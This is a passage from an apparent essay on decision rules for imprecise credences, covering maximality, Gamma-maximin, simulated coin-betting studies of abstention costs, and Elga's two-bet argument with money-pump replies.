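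Maximality depends only on the ends of the probability interval. The difference in value between two options changes at a constant rate as the probability rises, so one option beats another throughout the interval exactly when it does so at both ends. E-admissibility can also depend on the probabilities in between. If the interval runs from 0.45 to 0.65, and supporting the pause is worth 2p − 1, opposing it 1 − 2p and ignoring it 0, then ignoring it is E-admissible only because all three options tie at p = 0.5. It would not be E-admissible if 0.45 and 0.65 were the only two probabilities.

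The comparison with even odds is less accurate. As in the migration case, a slight extra reason would settle the matter only for someone with the precise credence. The lopsidedness of the interval doesn't affect the current verdict, but it does affect how much evidence it would take to change it. Evidence just over 1.22 times as likely if a pause lowers the risk as if it doesn't would move the whole interval above 0.5. Moving it all below 0.5 would take evidence more than 1.86 times as likely if a pause doesn't lower the risk as if it does.

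In a related comment thread, *Maximality seems asymmetrical and losing information?*, a commenter suggests that someone given a forecast of 10% to 40% should weigh the two ends equally and use 25%. The reply is that this is a complaint about imprecise credences, and that a critic of maximality has to show what is wrong with the rule when the credences really are imprecise.

*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* accepts imprecise credences but criticizes maximality. Suppose an action's expected value, compared with doing nothing, ranges from a tiny loss to a gain of a million. Maximality permits doing nothing because the action is worse in expectation under at least one distribution. An equally tiny piece of evidence could then remove the possible loss and make the action compulsory. The paper also argues that the ends of the range are usually vague, so there may be no fact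 about whether the action is optional or compulsory.

The essay grants that being better under every distribution may be enough to make an action better. But it disputes the further claim that, without such unanimity, there is no impartial reason to prefer either action. Maximality only determines which choices are permissible, but DiGiovanni's conclusion needs that stronger claim about reasons.

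The essay's alternative is a graded score. When an action's expected value ranges from below zero to above it, the score is

(lowest value + highest value) / (highest value − lowest value).

The score is 1 if the whole range is above zero and −1 if it is all below. With an interval from 0.79 to 0.99, migrating is worth between −0.5 and +9.5 and scores 0.9. With an interval from 0.7 to 0.9, migrating scores 0. The score rises smoothly to 1 as the lowest value approaches zero.

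When neither of two actions is better under every distribution, the essay compares them with a score, which is the difference between the midpoints of their ranges divided by the sum of their half-widths. One of the competition's judges pointed out that adding the same background consequences to both actions can reverse the result. In an example from the author's reply, action A is worth 1, −1, −1 and −1 under four distributions, and B is worth 0, 0, 0 and −2. The midpoints are 0 and −1, so the score favours A. Adding a background worth −1, −1, 1 and 1 to both actions changes A to 0, −2, 0 and 0, and B to −1, −1, 1 and −1. The midpoints are then −1 and 0, so the score favours B.

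The author suggests this may be acceptable, since the background affects what to expect overall. It would be awkward for a software agent, because its choice about one database could depend on an unrelated process that the choice doesn't affect. Maximality and E-admissibility avoid the problem because they compare options under one distribution at a time, so the background cancels out.

Another commenter defended maximality by arguing that if the set contains every distribution that the evidence fails to rule out, membership carries no further information, and there is no sense in which most of the set favours an action. The author replied that the set's vague edges suggest that plausibility comes in degrees. In the migration example, some values can be graded as more plausible than others, because only the gap in the log extends the interval beyond 0.82 to 0.88. For the total consequences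 of an AI pause, it is much harder to name evidence that would support such grading. DiGiovanni, as a judge, had some sympathy with the criticism of maximality but expected the indecision to return, since someone who can't tell whether the possible gain is larger than the possible loss can't tell whether the midpoint is positive either. The author accepted that some indecision would remain, but expected it to affect a much narrower range of cases.

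### Ways to complete the rules

In Levi's theory, as Schervish and colleagues describe it, the agent first discards every option that is not E-admissible, then applies considerations such as security, or how bad an option could turn out to be. In the migration, doing nothing and migrating are both E-admissible, and doing nothing is more secure. The agent should therefore migrate only if its lowest probability is at least 0.8, which is practically the same as Gamma-maximin's threshold. The two theories still differ over the sure 0.4, because Levi's agent discards it before considering security.

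The credal set determines when the agent considers security, but the preference for the more secure option is an additional assumption. If security means the worst possible outcome, the agent compares −40 with 0 without using the probabilities. Security doesn't always favour inaction. In the security-hole example, it favours shutting the service down.

Under the inertia rule, the agent keeps the default unless another option is better under every distribution, so it also leaves the database alone. But if an administrator has already scheduled the migration for tonight and the agent can only choose whether to cancel it, migrating is the default. The agent then lets the migration go ahead, even though the credal set and the payoffs are the same as before.

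Minimax regret is harder to predict because it depends on options that the agent doesn't take. Under this rule, the agent chose the review when the alternatives were migrating and doing nothing. Suppose it can also replace the backup, the option discussed earlier, which is worth 40 − 50p. At p = 0.7 replacing the backup is worth 5, so the largest regret of the review rises from 4.5 to 6.5. The largest regret of doing nothing is still 5, so the agent now does nothing. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, argues that rational choice under ambiguity aims at robustness, which depends on the context and may legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions. That view is reasonable for a person who can consider all the options, but a designer may find it less attractive, since adding an unused tool to an agent could change whether it asks for help.

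If the agent can choose by lottery, maximality and E-admissibility agree, but the agent is still undecided. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018) prove in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities* that a lottery is E-admissible exactly when all the options it might select are best under the same distribution. Migrating and doing nothing tie for best at 0.8, so E-admissibility permits every lottery between them, from certain migration to certain inaction. Minimax regret would pick the 50-50 lottery, which reduces the largest regret to 2.5. Again, the choice comes from the concern with regret, since the credal set gives no reason to prefer one lottery to another.

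An agent could instead pick at random from whatever the rules permit. *Self-recommending decision theories for imprecise probabilities* tests this policy for an agent whose probability for one of two possible worlds ranges from 0.3 to 0.4. The agent will face a choice among three options, and it considers every table of whole-number payoffs up to some maximum equally likely. At every probability in that range, picking at random from the options that E-admissibility or maximality permits has lower expected utility than maximising expected utility with the probability fixed at 0.35. So if the agent applies maximality to the choice of a decision rule, it has to reject maximality with random picking. The result doesn't count against an agent that has a better way of choosing among permitted options.

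Jansen and colleagues measure how far an option is E-admissible by the size of the set of distributions under which it is best. One of their measures is the greatest distance between two such distributions. In the interval from 0.7 to 0.9, migrating and doing nothing are each best over a stretch of 0.1. In the interval from 0.78 to 0.9, migrating is best over 0.1 and doing nothing over only 0.02. This seems a good reason to migrate, but the size of each stretch depends on the scale. In odds, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 are about 2.3, 4 and 9, so in the original interval the stretch where migrating is best is three times as long as the stretch where doing nothing is best. Treating equal stretches of probability as equally important is close to weighting the distributions evenly, which the credal set was supposed to avoid.

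Jansen and colleagues also propose a compromise between the two rules. A maximal option does at least as well as each rival under some distribution, which may differ from rival to rival, and the compromise permits the option if these distributions are close enough together. The review matches migrating at 0.7875 and doing nothing at 0.85, so the compromise permits it only if the designer tolerates a gap of 0.0625.

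Averaging and taking midpoints give a definite answer but discard most of the imprecision. The graded score ranks migrating above doing nothing whenever migrating has a positive midpoint, which happens when the midpoint of the credence interval is above 0.8. In this choice, the agent acts just like a precise agent whose credence is that midpoint. The width of the interval affects the strength of the preference but not which action is preferred.

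Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, require the decision maker to supply the completion. A forecaster reports a credal set, and the decision maker aggregates it with a rule such as averaging or taking the worst case. They argue that the forecaster can't remove the indecision alone without also removing the uncertainty.

The aggregation rule also affects whether the forecaster has a reason to be honest. Singh and colleagues show that if the forecaster and decision maker don't communicate, earlier impossibility results apply, and no scoring rule makes the true credal set the uniquely best report. If the forecaster knows exactly which aggregation rule the decision maker will use, it may be able to manipulate the decision. Singh and colleagues propose that the decision maker reveal only its probability of using each rule, and they construct a randomised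 score under which the forecaster does best by reporting the true set.

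## What abstaining cost in simulated betting

An agent that abstains for lack of evidence gives up whatever it could have gained by acting. Researchers have measured this loss by letting computer players with different rules bet on the same coin tosses, a game that Kyburg and Teng (1999) introduced in *Choosing Among Interpretations of Probability*. Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis (2024) used it in *The Ambiguity Dilemma for Imprecise Bayesians* to compare nine rules for imprecise credences with an ordinary Bayesian. None of the nine earned more than the Bayesian with any coin, and all earned less when the coin was strongly biased.

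They call this the Ambiguity Dilemma. A wider credal set represents ignorance more faithfully, but in their tests, agents with wider sets learned more slowly from the tosses and made less money.

### The game

A follow-up study, *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions* (Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues, 2024), gives the fullest account of how often each player abstained. In each game the players watch four tosses of a coin whose bias they don't know and may then bet on the fifth. The computer picks a price δ at random between 0 and 1. A bet on heads wins 1 − δ or loses δ, a bet on tails wins δ or loses 1 − δ, and abstaining pays 0. If p is the probability of heads, a bet on heads has an expected value of p − δ and a bet on tails δ − p. A test consists of 1,000 games with the same coin, and the players remember every toss. The researchers ran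 1,000 tests for each of five coins, which land heads 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the time.

The benchmark is a Bayesian with a flat prior, which treats every possible bias as equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, its credence in heads is (1 + h)/(2 + n). The other players have a credal set that runs from Beta(1, 99) to Beta(99, 1). An agent with the prior Beta(a, b) has a credence in heads of (a + h)/(a + b + n), as if it had already counted a heads and b tails. The interval for heads therefore starts at 0.01 to 0.99, and after n tosses it runs from

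(1 + h)/(100 + n) to (99 + h)/(100 + n).

Its width is 98/(100 + n), whatever the tosses show.

Suppose 24 of the first 25 tosses land heads and the price is 0.55. The Gamma-maximin player's interval is then 0.2 to 0.984. At worst, a bet on heads is worth −0.35 and a bet on tails is worth −0.434, so the player abstains. The flat-prior player's credence is 25/27, or about 0.93, so it values a bet on heads at +0.38 and takes it. The Gamma-maximin player's interval is still 0.78 wide, and it takes 390 tosses to narrow to 0.2.

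### How often the players abstained

The table gives each player's choice in this example and the average number of games in which it abstained. The optimist weights an option's best expected value at 0.75 and its worst at 0.25, and the pessimist does the reverse. The maximum-entropy player uses whichever probability in the interval is closest to one half.

| Player | Choice after 24 heads in 25 tosses | Abstentions in 1,000 games |
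|---|---|---|
| Flat-prior Bayesian | Heads | 0 |
| Optimist | Heads | 0 |
| Maximum entropy | Tails | 0 |
| Minimax regret | Abstain | 25 |
| Pessimist | Abstain | 38 |
| Gamma-maximin | Abstain | 77 |
| Interval dominance | Random choice of all three | about 26 |

The Gamma-maximin player's count of 77 follows from the width formula. This player abstains exactly when the price falls inside its interval, and since every price is equally likely, the probability of abstaining equals the interval's width. Adding up that width, 98/(100 + n), over the 1,000 games gives 77. The pessimist abstains in the middle half of the interval and the regret player in the middle third, so their counts are lower. Another player gives the worst case less weight as the interval narrows. It abstained in 58 games, although its published formula implies only about 19, so the program may have used a different weighting.

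Among the imprecise players, the optimist earned the most and the Gamma-maximin player the least. The regret and pessimist players came in between and did not differ significantly from each other. The maximum-entropy player did as well as any other when the coin was fair but poorly when it was strongly biased, as its bet on tails after 24 heads would suggest.

### The price of abstaining

The optimist bets like a precise Bayesian with the single prior Beta(50, 50). It bets on heads when the price is below the midpoint of its interval and on tails when the price is above it. That midpoint, (50 + h)/(100 + n), is the Bayesian's credence. The optimist therefore acts as if it had already seen 50 heads and 50 tails, and comparing it with the other players separates the cost of abstaining from the cost of learning slowly.

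The Gamma-maximin player makes the same bets as the optimist when the price is outside the interval, and abstains when it is inside. Take two prices inside the interval, one a distance x below the midpoint m and the other x above it. The optimist bets on heads at the first and on tails at the second, and its expected profits add up to

(p − m + x) + (m + x − p) = 2x,

whatever the coin's true bias. Averaged over all prices, abstaining therefore costs w²/4 a game, where w is the interval's width. In the first game this is 0.22, and over 1,000 games it adds up to 4.6. A player that knew the coin's bias would make 250 with a fair coin and 410 with a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, so over the whole test abstaining costs between 1% and 2% of the available profit.

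Slow learning costs extra when the coin is biased. By the same kind of calculation, the optimist makes about 3 less than the flat-prior player over 1,000 games with the 90% coin, 0.6 less with the 70% coin, and about the same with a fair one. These differences are small because the interval eventually narrows. In the first game with the 90% coin, the flat-prior player can expect to make 0.38 and the Gamma-maximin player only 0.04.

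### Net losses

Someone might accept a lower profit in return for fewer losses, so Radzvilas and colleagues also counted how often each player's running total was below zero. The flat-prior player did best, with the regret and pessimist players close behind. The Gamma-maximin player did worse than the optimist, and the interval-dominance player did worst by a wide margin.

Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis, in *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, explain that some lost bets are inevitable, and a player that has abstained has fewer early winnings to cover them. The interval-dominance player also risks money for no average gain when the price is inside its interval, because it then picks at random among the two bets and abstaining. The expected values of the two bets cancel out, so on average it earns nothing from these choices, just as if it had abstained. The same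 would happen to an agent that picked at random from the options maximality permits.

This test counts how often a player is behind but does not measure by how much, and the size of the loss matters most for an agent that might wipe a database. Radzvilas and colleagues chose the test because a stricter one would require them to decide what size of loss is unacceptable.

### Learning faster

The follow-up study mainly tested whether a different way of updating would help. Dempster–Shafer theory assigns some of the evidence to each outcome, leaves the rest uncommitted, and has its own rule for combining old evidence with new. Its intervals are never wider than the imprecise Bayesian's, but here they were barely narrower. After 24 heads in 25 tosses, the interval is 0.206 to 0.976 instead of 0.2 to 0.984. The Gamma-maximin player abstained in 76 games instead of 77, and neither profits nor net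 losses changed detectably under any of the decision rules.

In *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025) tried two other methods. One of them, Alpha Cut, discards any distribution that predicted the tosses much less well than the best one in the set. An optimist did no better with it than without it. Suppose eight of the first nine tosses land heads and the price is 0.7. The flat-prior player has a credence of 0.82 in heads and bets on heads, but the optimist bets on tails with or without Alpha Cut. Alpha Cut raises the lower probability of heads to 0.74 and that of tails to 0.69, which can't both be right because they sum to more than 1.

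The other method, Calibration, replaces the credal set with a confidence interval calculated from the tosses. An optimist that used 50% confidence intervals matched the flat-prior player, even though it started with the interval from 0 to 1. Peden and colleagues conclude that Calibration can escape the Ambiguity Dilemma, though it makes earlier and later choices less consistent with each other. This result doesn't support abstaining, because the optimist never abstains when it puts a weight of 0.75 on the best case, since at least one of the two bets always scores above zero.

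An ordinary credal set could also narrow much faster from the same initial interval. A set running from Beta(0.02, 1.98) to Beta(1.98, 0.02) starts at 0.01 to 0.99, but its width after n tosses is only 1.96/(2 + n). After 24 heads in 25 tosses, the interval is 0.89 to 0.96, and even the Gamma-maximin player bets on heads at a price of 0.55. Over 1,000 games, that player would abstain about three times, at a total cost of 0.05.

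So the measured cost comes mostly from priors in the set that respond slowly to evidence. A defender of the dilemma can answer that an ignorant agent has no grounds for excluding such priors, for example Beta(50, 50). But the same argument would admit every beta distribution, and Peden and colleagues note that the interval then stays at 0 to 1 even after 100 heads in a row. The agent can learn only if some priors are left out, and the choice of which ones determines how long it abstains.

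The choice of prior affects precise agents' earnings too. In one of Kyburg and Teng's comparisons, averaged over the five coins, a Bayesian with a flat prior made 0.32 per bet and one whose prior strongly favored heads made 0.26. Radzvilas and colleagues accept that many precise Bayesians would do worse than their imprecise players, so the result supports the flat prior in this game more than it supports precise credences in general.

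### When bets are scarce

Abstaining did pay in some of Kyburg and Teng's tests, where each player could make only a limited number of bets. The interval player bet only when the price was outside a 90% confidence interval. The Bayesian player bet at whatever price was offered on the last tosses, when it had the most evidence. The table shows the average profit per permitted bet in a series of 20 tosses.

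| Bets permitted | Flat-prior Bayesian | Interval player |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

When it can make only two bets, the interval player gains by waiting for a good price. It averaged 0.41 per bet with a fair coin, while even a player that knew the coin was fair would average only 0.25 by betting at random prices. But a precise Bayesian could also save its bets for good prices, and Kyburg and Teng recommend testing a more refined Bayesian strategy. Their result is mainly evidence that an agent with limited opportunities should be selective, which doesn't require imprecise credences.

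### When a mistake is very expensive

The betting game favors an agent that acts early. No bet can lose more than 1, the coin never changes, and an agent that is wrong about heads can usually profit by betting on tails. Radzvilas and colleagues suggest that designers who want an AI system to make successful practical decisions might do without credal sets in problems similar to this one, but they caution against extending their results to other kinds of problem.

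They also propose a variant in which abstaining would help. Players can bet on the share of heads in all 5,000 tosses of a test, and they argue that the flat-prior player would be confident of a share near one half and lose money early on. That argument is mistaken because a flat prior over the coin's bias makes every number of heads from 0 to 5,000 equally likely. It would hold for an agent that was sure the coin was fair.

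A bet with a large possible loss makes a better test. Suppose the only bet available wins 1 on heads and loses 20 on tails. It is worth taking only if the probability of heads is above 20/21, or about 0.952. After 24 heads in 25 tosses, the flat-prior player's credence in heads is 0.93, so it abstains, as does the Gamma-maximin player. After 24 heads in 24 tosses, the flat-prior player's credence is 0.96, so it bets, while the Gamma-maximin player, with a lower probability of 0.20, abstains and loses nothing. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, the bet has an expected loss of 1.1, and such a coin produces 24 heads in a row about 8% of the time. None of the study's five coins lands heads more than 90% of the time, so abstaining is always right at these stakes.

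But if the coin lands heads 99% of the time, each bet is worth +0.79. The Gamma-maximin player would typically abstain for about 500 games before its lower probability passed the threshold, forgoing almost 400 in expected profit. If every coin is either a 90% coin or a 99% coin, betting after 24 straight heads is worthwhile on average if at least one coin in eight is a 99% coin. Even when the possible loss is large, the extra caution is therefore justified only if very reliable coins are rarer than the precise agent's prior implies.

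Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, simulated a driving task in which a crash is a severe loss. The car can take a long, safe route or a short one across three hazardous cells, where it crashes in about 27% of drives. The agents planned from a fixed set of records, which might contain only a few observations of each hazardous cell. One agent applied Gamma-maximin to the average of its worst outcomes and never crashed. A second agent also considered its worst outcomes but used a single estimate of the crash probability. When the records contained no crashes, it estimated the probability as zero and took the short route.

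A flat-prior Bayesian would not have made that error, since after k safe crossings of a cell it would still assign a crash there probability 1/(k + 2). The short route has the higher expected reward even when crashes are counted, so an agent that maximises expected reward should take it. The credal agent's perfect record is therefore partly due to its greater concern with bad outcomes, which an agent with precise credences can share. The second agent also took the safe route once it could learn from the records how dangerous the cells were.

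## Whether an abstaining agent can be exploited

The simulated players that abstained gave up profits that were never certain. Critics of imprecise credences make the more serious charge that an agent with such credences can incur a guaranteed loss or turn down a guaranteed profit.

An agent accepts a sure loss if its choices leave it worse off than when it started, whatever the facts turn out to be. It passes up a sure gain if other available choices would have left it better off, whatever the facts. Passing up sure gains doesn't make the agent poorer, but accepting a sure loss is more dangerous because anyone who knows how the agent chooses can offer it the same trades repeatedly and keep the proceeds.

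### Elga's two bets

The charge about sure gains is central to Elga's case for precise credences. In the example, an agent cares only about money and values every dollar equally. It knows in advance that it will be offered two bets, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. The agent's evidence supports any probability of H from 0.1 to 0.8, and it will learn nothing about H between the offers.

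| Bets taken | If H is true | If H is false | Expected value across the credal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| A only | −$10 | $15 | −$5 to $12.50 |
| B only | $15 | −$10 | −$7.50 to $10 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If p is the probability of H, A is worth 15 − 25p and B is worth 25p − 10. An agent with a precise credence takes A if p is below 0.6 and B if p is above 0.4. Every credence meets at least one of these conditions, so the agent takes at least one bet.

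Elga's argument has four premises:

1. If a perfectly rational agent can have imprecise credences, there must be an acceptable rule for how those credences limit what it may do.
2. An acceptable rule forbids refusing both bets, because taking both is $5 better whatever happens, and the agent can see this in advance.
3. An acceptable rule does not fix exact betting odds for everything. It would be strange if evidence too weak to support an exact credence supported exact odds.
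4. An acceptable rule does not make the agent change its opinion without new evidence, or treat two choices differently when they are alike in everything the agent cares about.

Elga goes through the possible rules, finds that each one violates a premise, and concludes that perfect rationality requires precise credences.

Elga does not argue for the ban on refusing both bets, beyond inviting readers to imagine an agent that refuses them. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, shows that the ban does not follow from the principle that an agent should never choose an option that is worse than another in every case. That principle applies to a single choice, and this agent never makes a single choice between accepting both bets and refusing both.

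The demand for open prices rules out the midpoint rule, which treats the interval from 0.1 to 0.8 as a credence of 0.45. An agent that follows this rule takes both bets, but it must also put a value of exactly $45 on a ticket that pays $100 if H is true. Elga finds that exact value as hard to justify as a credence of exactly 0.45.

Elga (2012) adds, in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, that the rule has a more serious problem than the original paper claimed, because Sarah Moss had shown that it can lead to bets that no precise agent would make. Suppose three firms compete for a contract and the agent knows nothing about their chances, so its probability that each firm will win runs from 0 to 1, with a midpoint of 0.5. If the agent values tickets one at a time, it will pay $45 for each of three tickets that pay $100 if a different firm wins, spending $135 in total for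 a guaranteed $100.

### How the rules handle the bets

Maximality permits the agent to refuse both bets, because refusing A is better at p = 0.8, where A has an expected loss of $5, and refusing B is better at p = 0.1, where B has an expected loss of $7.50. E-admissibility also permits both refusals. Elga reports that Levi accepts this consequence and sees no obligation to use the same distribution for both choices.

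Knowing that B is coming doesn't change this. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to take B whether or not it has taken A. Taking A then changes its expected winnings by exactly what A is worth, which is −$5 at p = 0.8, so it may still refuse A. Chandler uses an argument of this kind to prove that E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance can all permit refusing both bets, even if the agent is certain that it will remember its first choice and choose rationally at the second. (The printed proof uses a distribution under which H is certainly false, where taking A is in fact better. A distribution under which H is certainly true gives the intended result.)

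Under the inertia rule, the agent keeps what it has unless a change is better at every probability in its credal set, so it must refuse both bets when they are offered one at a time. Foresight doesn't help here either. The agent can work out before the first offer that if it took A, it would then refuse B, because adding B would make it worse off at p = 0.1. It is therefore choosing between A alone and nothing, and it refuses A. It would accept the two bets as a package, because a certain $5 is better than nothing at every probability.

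A Gamma-maximin agent also refuses both bets if it considers each one separately, but it takes both if it reasons backwards from the last choice. Mahtani (2016) works through the steps in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*. If the agent has already taken A, it would take B, because the two bets together give it a certain $5, while A alone is worth −$5 at worst. If it has refused A, it would also refuse B, which is worth −$7.50 at worst. At the first offer, the agent is therefore in effect choosing between $5 and nothing, so it takes A.

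In the original paper, Elga listed Gamma-maximin among the rules that can allow an agent to refuse both bets. He withdraws that claim in the errata, crediting the correction to Teddy Seidenfeld and, independently, to Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich. He now accepts that the paper's criticisms don't apply to the rule when the agent foresees its own later choice.

Chandler proves this for any interval. If the lowest probability of H is above 0.4, an agent that refused A would take B. If it is 0.4 or less, refusing A is worth at most $0 in the worst case, while taking A is worth at least $5. Either way, the agent takes at least one bet. The proof assumes that the agent knows B will be offered and knows its own credal set. The agent must also be certain that it will not change its view of H, will remember whether it took A, and will follow the rule at the second offer.

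This agent still differs from any precise agent because it refuses both A and B when each is offered alone. A precise agent would need a credence of at least 0.6 to refuse A and at most 0.4 to refuse B, so no single credence would lead it to refuse both.

Gamma-maximin fits less well with the demand for open prices. With the interval from 0.1 to 0.8, the agent will pay up to exactly $10 for the $100 ticket and will sell one short only for more than $80. Seamus Bradley (2019), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, calls the rule too precise because it ranks all the options, although one reason for having imprecise credences was to let an agent suspend judgement. Elga's remaining complaint is that the rule sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information.

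### Money pumps

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with less than it had at the start. The essay *Why Not Subagents?* describes an agent that prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. No utility function fits these preferences, because if "no preference" meant equal utility, pepperoni and mushroom would have to be equal too. If the agent accepts any swap it has no preference against, it will swap pepperoni for anchovy and then anchovy for mushroom.

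The migration agent with an interval from 0.7 to 0.9 is in a similar position. Suppose it can book tonight's migration for free and cancel the booking for a fee of 1. Maximality permits booking, because at 0.9 migrating is worth +5. It then permits cancelling, because at 0.7 paying the fee is better than a migration worth −5. The agent now has no booking, has lost the fee, and can book again.

An agent that follows the inertia rule neither books the migration nor cancels one that somebody else has booked. As long as its credal set stays the same, every change it makes is an improvement at every probability in the set. After any number of changes, it therefore has something better at every one of those probabilities than what it started with, so it can't have accepted a sure loss. It needs no memory or foresight to do this, only a correct view of what it has now. But the rule also makes it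 refuse Elga's bets and miss the $5.

The outcome also depends on which bets the agent already holds. Suppose it owns both of Elga's bets and can cancel either for $1. Under the inertia rule, it keeps both and gets the $5, which it would have missed by refusing each bet if they had been offered one at a time. Maximality permits it to cancel A, because cancelling is better at p = 0.8, and then to cancel B, because cancelling is better at p = 0.1. The agent would then be certain to lose $2.

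A Gamma-maximin agent must cancel both bets if it values each separately, because each has a negative lower expectation, but it keeps both if it values everything it owns together. Two copies of the agent that each manage one bet and share no records would therefore turn a sure gain of $5 into a sure loss of $2.

### Losses that are permitted but not required

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an agent with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. As Seamus Bradley describes their view, a decision theory may permit an agent to accept a sure loss but should not oblige it to. Maximality meets that standard in these examples. It permits the agent to book and cancel forever, but also to leave the database alone and to take both of Elga's bets.

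This reply requires no memory or foresight, and it keeps the agent just as different from a precise one. It is a reasonable position on which choices are irrational, but a program still has to select one of the permitted options, and it can do badly even if nobody is trying to exploit it. If the agent tosses a fair coin at each of Elga's offers, it refuses both bets a quarter of the time and gains $2.50 on average, half of what it could have had for certain. If it tosses a coin at each opportunity to book or cancel the migration, it cancels at about a quarter of them, so 100 opportunities cost it about 25.

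### Predicting one's own choices

Mahtani objects to the backward-reasoning reply because people with imprecise credences usually can't predict their own bets. Suppose a bet pays $1 if it rains in London at midday on a particular day years from now. Someone whose probability of rain runs from 0.1 to 0.8 will reliably buy the bet at 5 cents and refuse it at 90. At 45 cents they might buy or refuse it on a whim, given the same evidence and preferences. Mahtani compares this to guessing whether a jar contains at least 150 sweets. A person who can't predict what they will do about the later bet, B, can't reason backwards from it.

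This describes people well, but engineers can program an agent to follow Gamma-maximin, which makes its choice about B easy to predict. Mahtani thinks such stable behavior would remove the reason for calling the agent's credences imprecise, since unstable betting is typical of the cases that motivate the idea. But there can be other reasons to call a designed agent's credences imprecise. Its engineers may have given it a set of distributions because their records didn't rule any of them out, and Gamma-maximin uses the whole set to calculate each worst case.

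Mahtani thinks Elga's position has difficulties too. If rational agents always have precise credences and bet accordingly, nearly everyone is irrational. They would also have to be irrational in the everyday sense, because refusing both bets is a mistake anyone can recognise.

### Making a plan and keeping to it

Elga considers three ways to make the choice about B depend on the choice about A. One is to let the agent's choices narrow its credal set, so that refusing A would leave an interval of 0.6–0.8 and make B attractive. But a refusal is not evidence about H. If it were, someone unsure about the weather should become confident that it will rain after putting on a rain poncho.

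Another proposal is that when an agent refuses A, it should form a plan to take B and then carry it out. The last proposal is to assess sequences of choices as well as single choices. On this view, each refusal is rational, but refusing both is not.

Elga answers both proposals with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation she has refused A and is considering B, and in another B is the only bet she ever hears about. Her beliefs about H and the money at stake are the same in both. Elga concludes that rationality can't require her to take B in one situation and let her refuse it in the other. If breaking a plan costs her no money, a rule against breaking plans is arbitrary.

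Philosophers who defend resolute choice, such as David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, hold that a rational agent should sometimes keep to a plan because agents that do so get more of what they want. Elga's argument is hard to fault if the only question is what Sally should do at the second offer, since her refusal of A changes nothing about B. But a designer decides in advance how an agent will behave across both offers. Designing Sally to keep to her plans ensures that she takes at least one bet, whereas otherwise she may refuse both.

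To benefit, the agent has to know about both offers at the start and remember its plan. In Elga's example, each plan it could sensibly choose is also the best plan for some agent with precise credences. Taking only bet A is best if that agent's credence is below 0.4, taking both bets if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and taking only bet B if it is above 0.6. So to tell that an agent's credences were imprecise, an observer would have to see it choose different plans on different occasions with the same evidence.

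In July 2026 Vasco Grilo revived the debate by posting a summary of Elga's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum and endorsing the paper's conclusion. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote the summary, and Elga saw nothing wrong with it after a quick look. If Elga is right, Grilo need not worry about DiGiovanni's argument about impartial altruism, because it relies on imprecise credences.

A commenter named Evan replied that an agent that knows B is coming has four options (A, B, both or neither) and can discard "neither" because "both" is always better. Grilo posted objections that Claude had written on Elga's behalf. Claude argued that the agent still makes two separate choices, however much it knows in advance, and that Evan was assessing whole sequences of choices, an approach Elga had already rejected. Evan had conceded that his idea was close to that approach.

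Claude also objects that precise credences have an advantage when the agent isn't warned that there will be two bets. A precise agent still takes at least one of them. An imprecise agent can't get the same protection by planning, because it can't plan for an offer it doesn't expect.

In the comments on the summary of Elga's paper, Michael St Jules proposed a different solution that involves no commitment. The agent might end up with neither bet if it refuses A, but not if it takes A. So taking A is better in some cases, and neither choice is clearly better in the rest. St Jules would ignore the rest and take A.

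Claude replied that this works only if the agent would take B after taking A but refuse it after refusing A. That is correct for maximality alone, because an agent that is equally likely to take B whether or not it took A does better at p = 0.8 by refusing A. St Jules in effect adds a principle to maximality that stops the agent from refusing both. But the agent must then also give up taking only B, which is the best plan if H is probable.

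Seamus Bradley describes a similar rule proposed by Rohan Sud. If some of the agent's choices could be part of a sequence that is not best under any distribution, and others could not, the agent must pick one of the others. The rule requires the agent to look ahead but not to remember a plan. With Elga's bets, the agent must take A. The rule fails in a related problem by the economist Peter Hammond, where every first choice could lead to a bad sequence.

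### Acting on one credence at a time

In Moss's theory, as Seamus Bradley explains it, an agent identifies with one distribution in its credal set at a time and maximises expected utility according to it. The agent can switch distributions, but does so rarely and not as a strategy. Elga's offers come in quick succession, so the agent will normally use the same distribution for both and take at least one bet. It has to keep track of which distribution it is using, but doesn't need to know which offers are coming. Mahtani notes that, on Moss's view, refusing both bets can be reasonable if the agent has changed its mind between offers, for instance after a long time and a lot of thought.

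On Susanna Rinard's theory, which Seamus Bradley also discusses, an action is determinately permissible only if every distribution in the set permits it. Some distributions permit refusing bet A and others don't, so it is indeterminate whether the agent may refuse it. No distribution permits refusing both bets, so refusing both is determinately forbidden. *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence* (Roberts 2013) also answers Elga by treating imprecise credences as a case of vagueness.

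Seamus Bradley tests the theories of Moss, Rinard and Sud with a version of Daniel Ellsberg's well-known urn problem. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw a marble, put it back and draw again. Before either draw, the agent makes two choices:

- It can win 1 if the first marble is red, or win 1 if it is blue.
- It can win 1 if the second marble is not blue, or win 1 if it is not red.

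Many people choose "red" and then "not red", because they know these have probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. No agent with precise credences can strictly prefer both, because the first preference requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the opposite.

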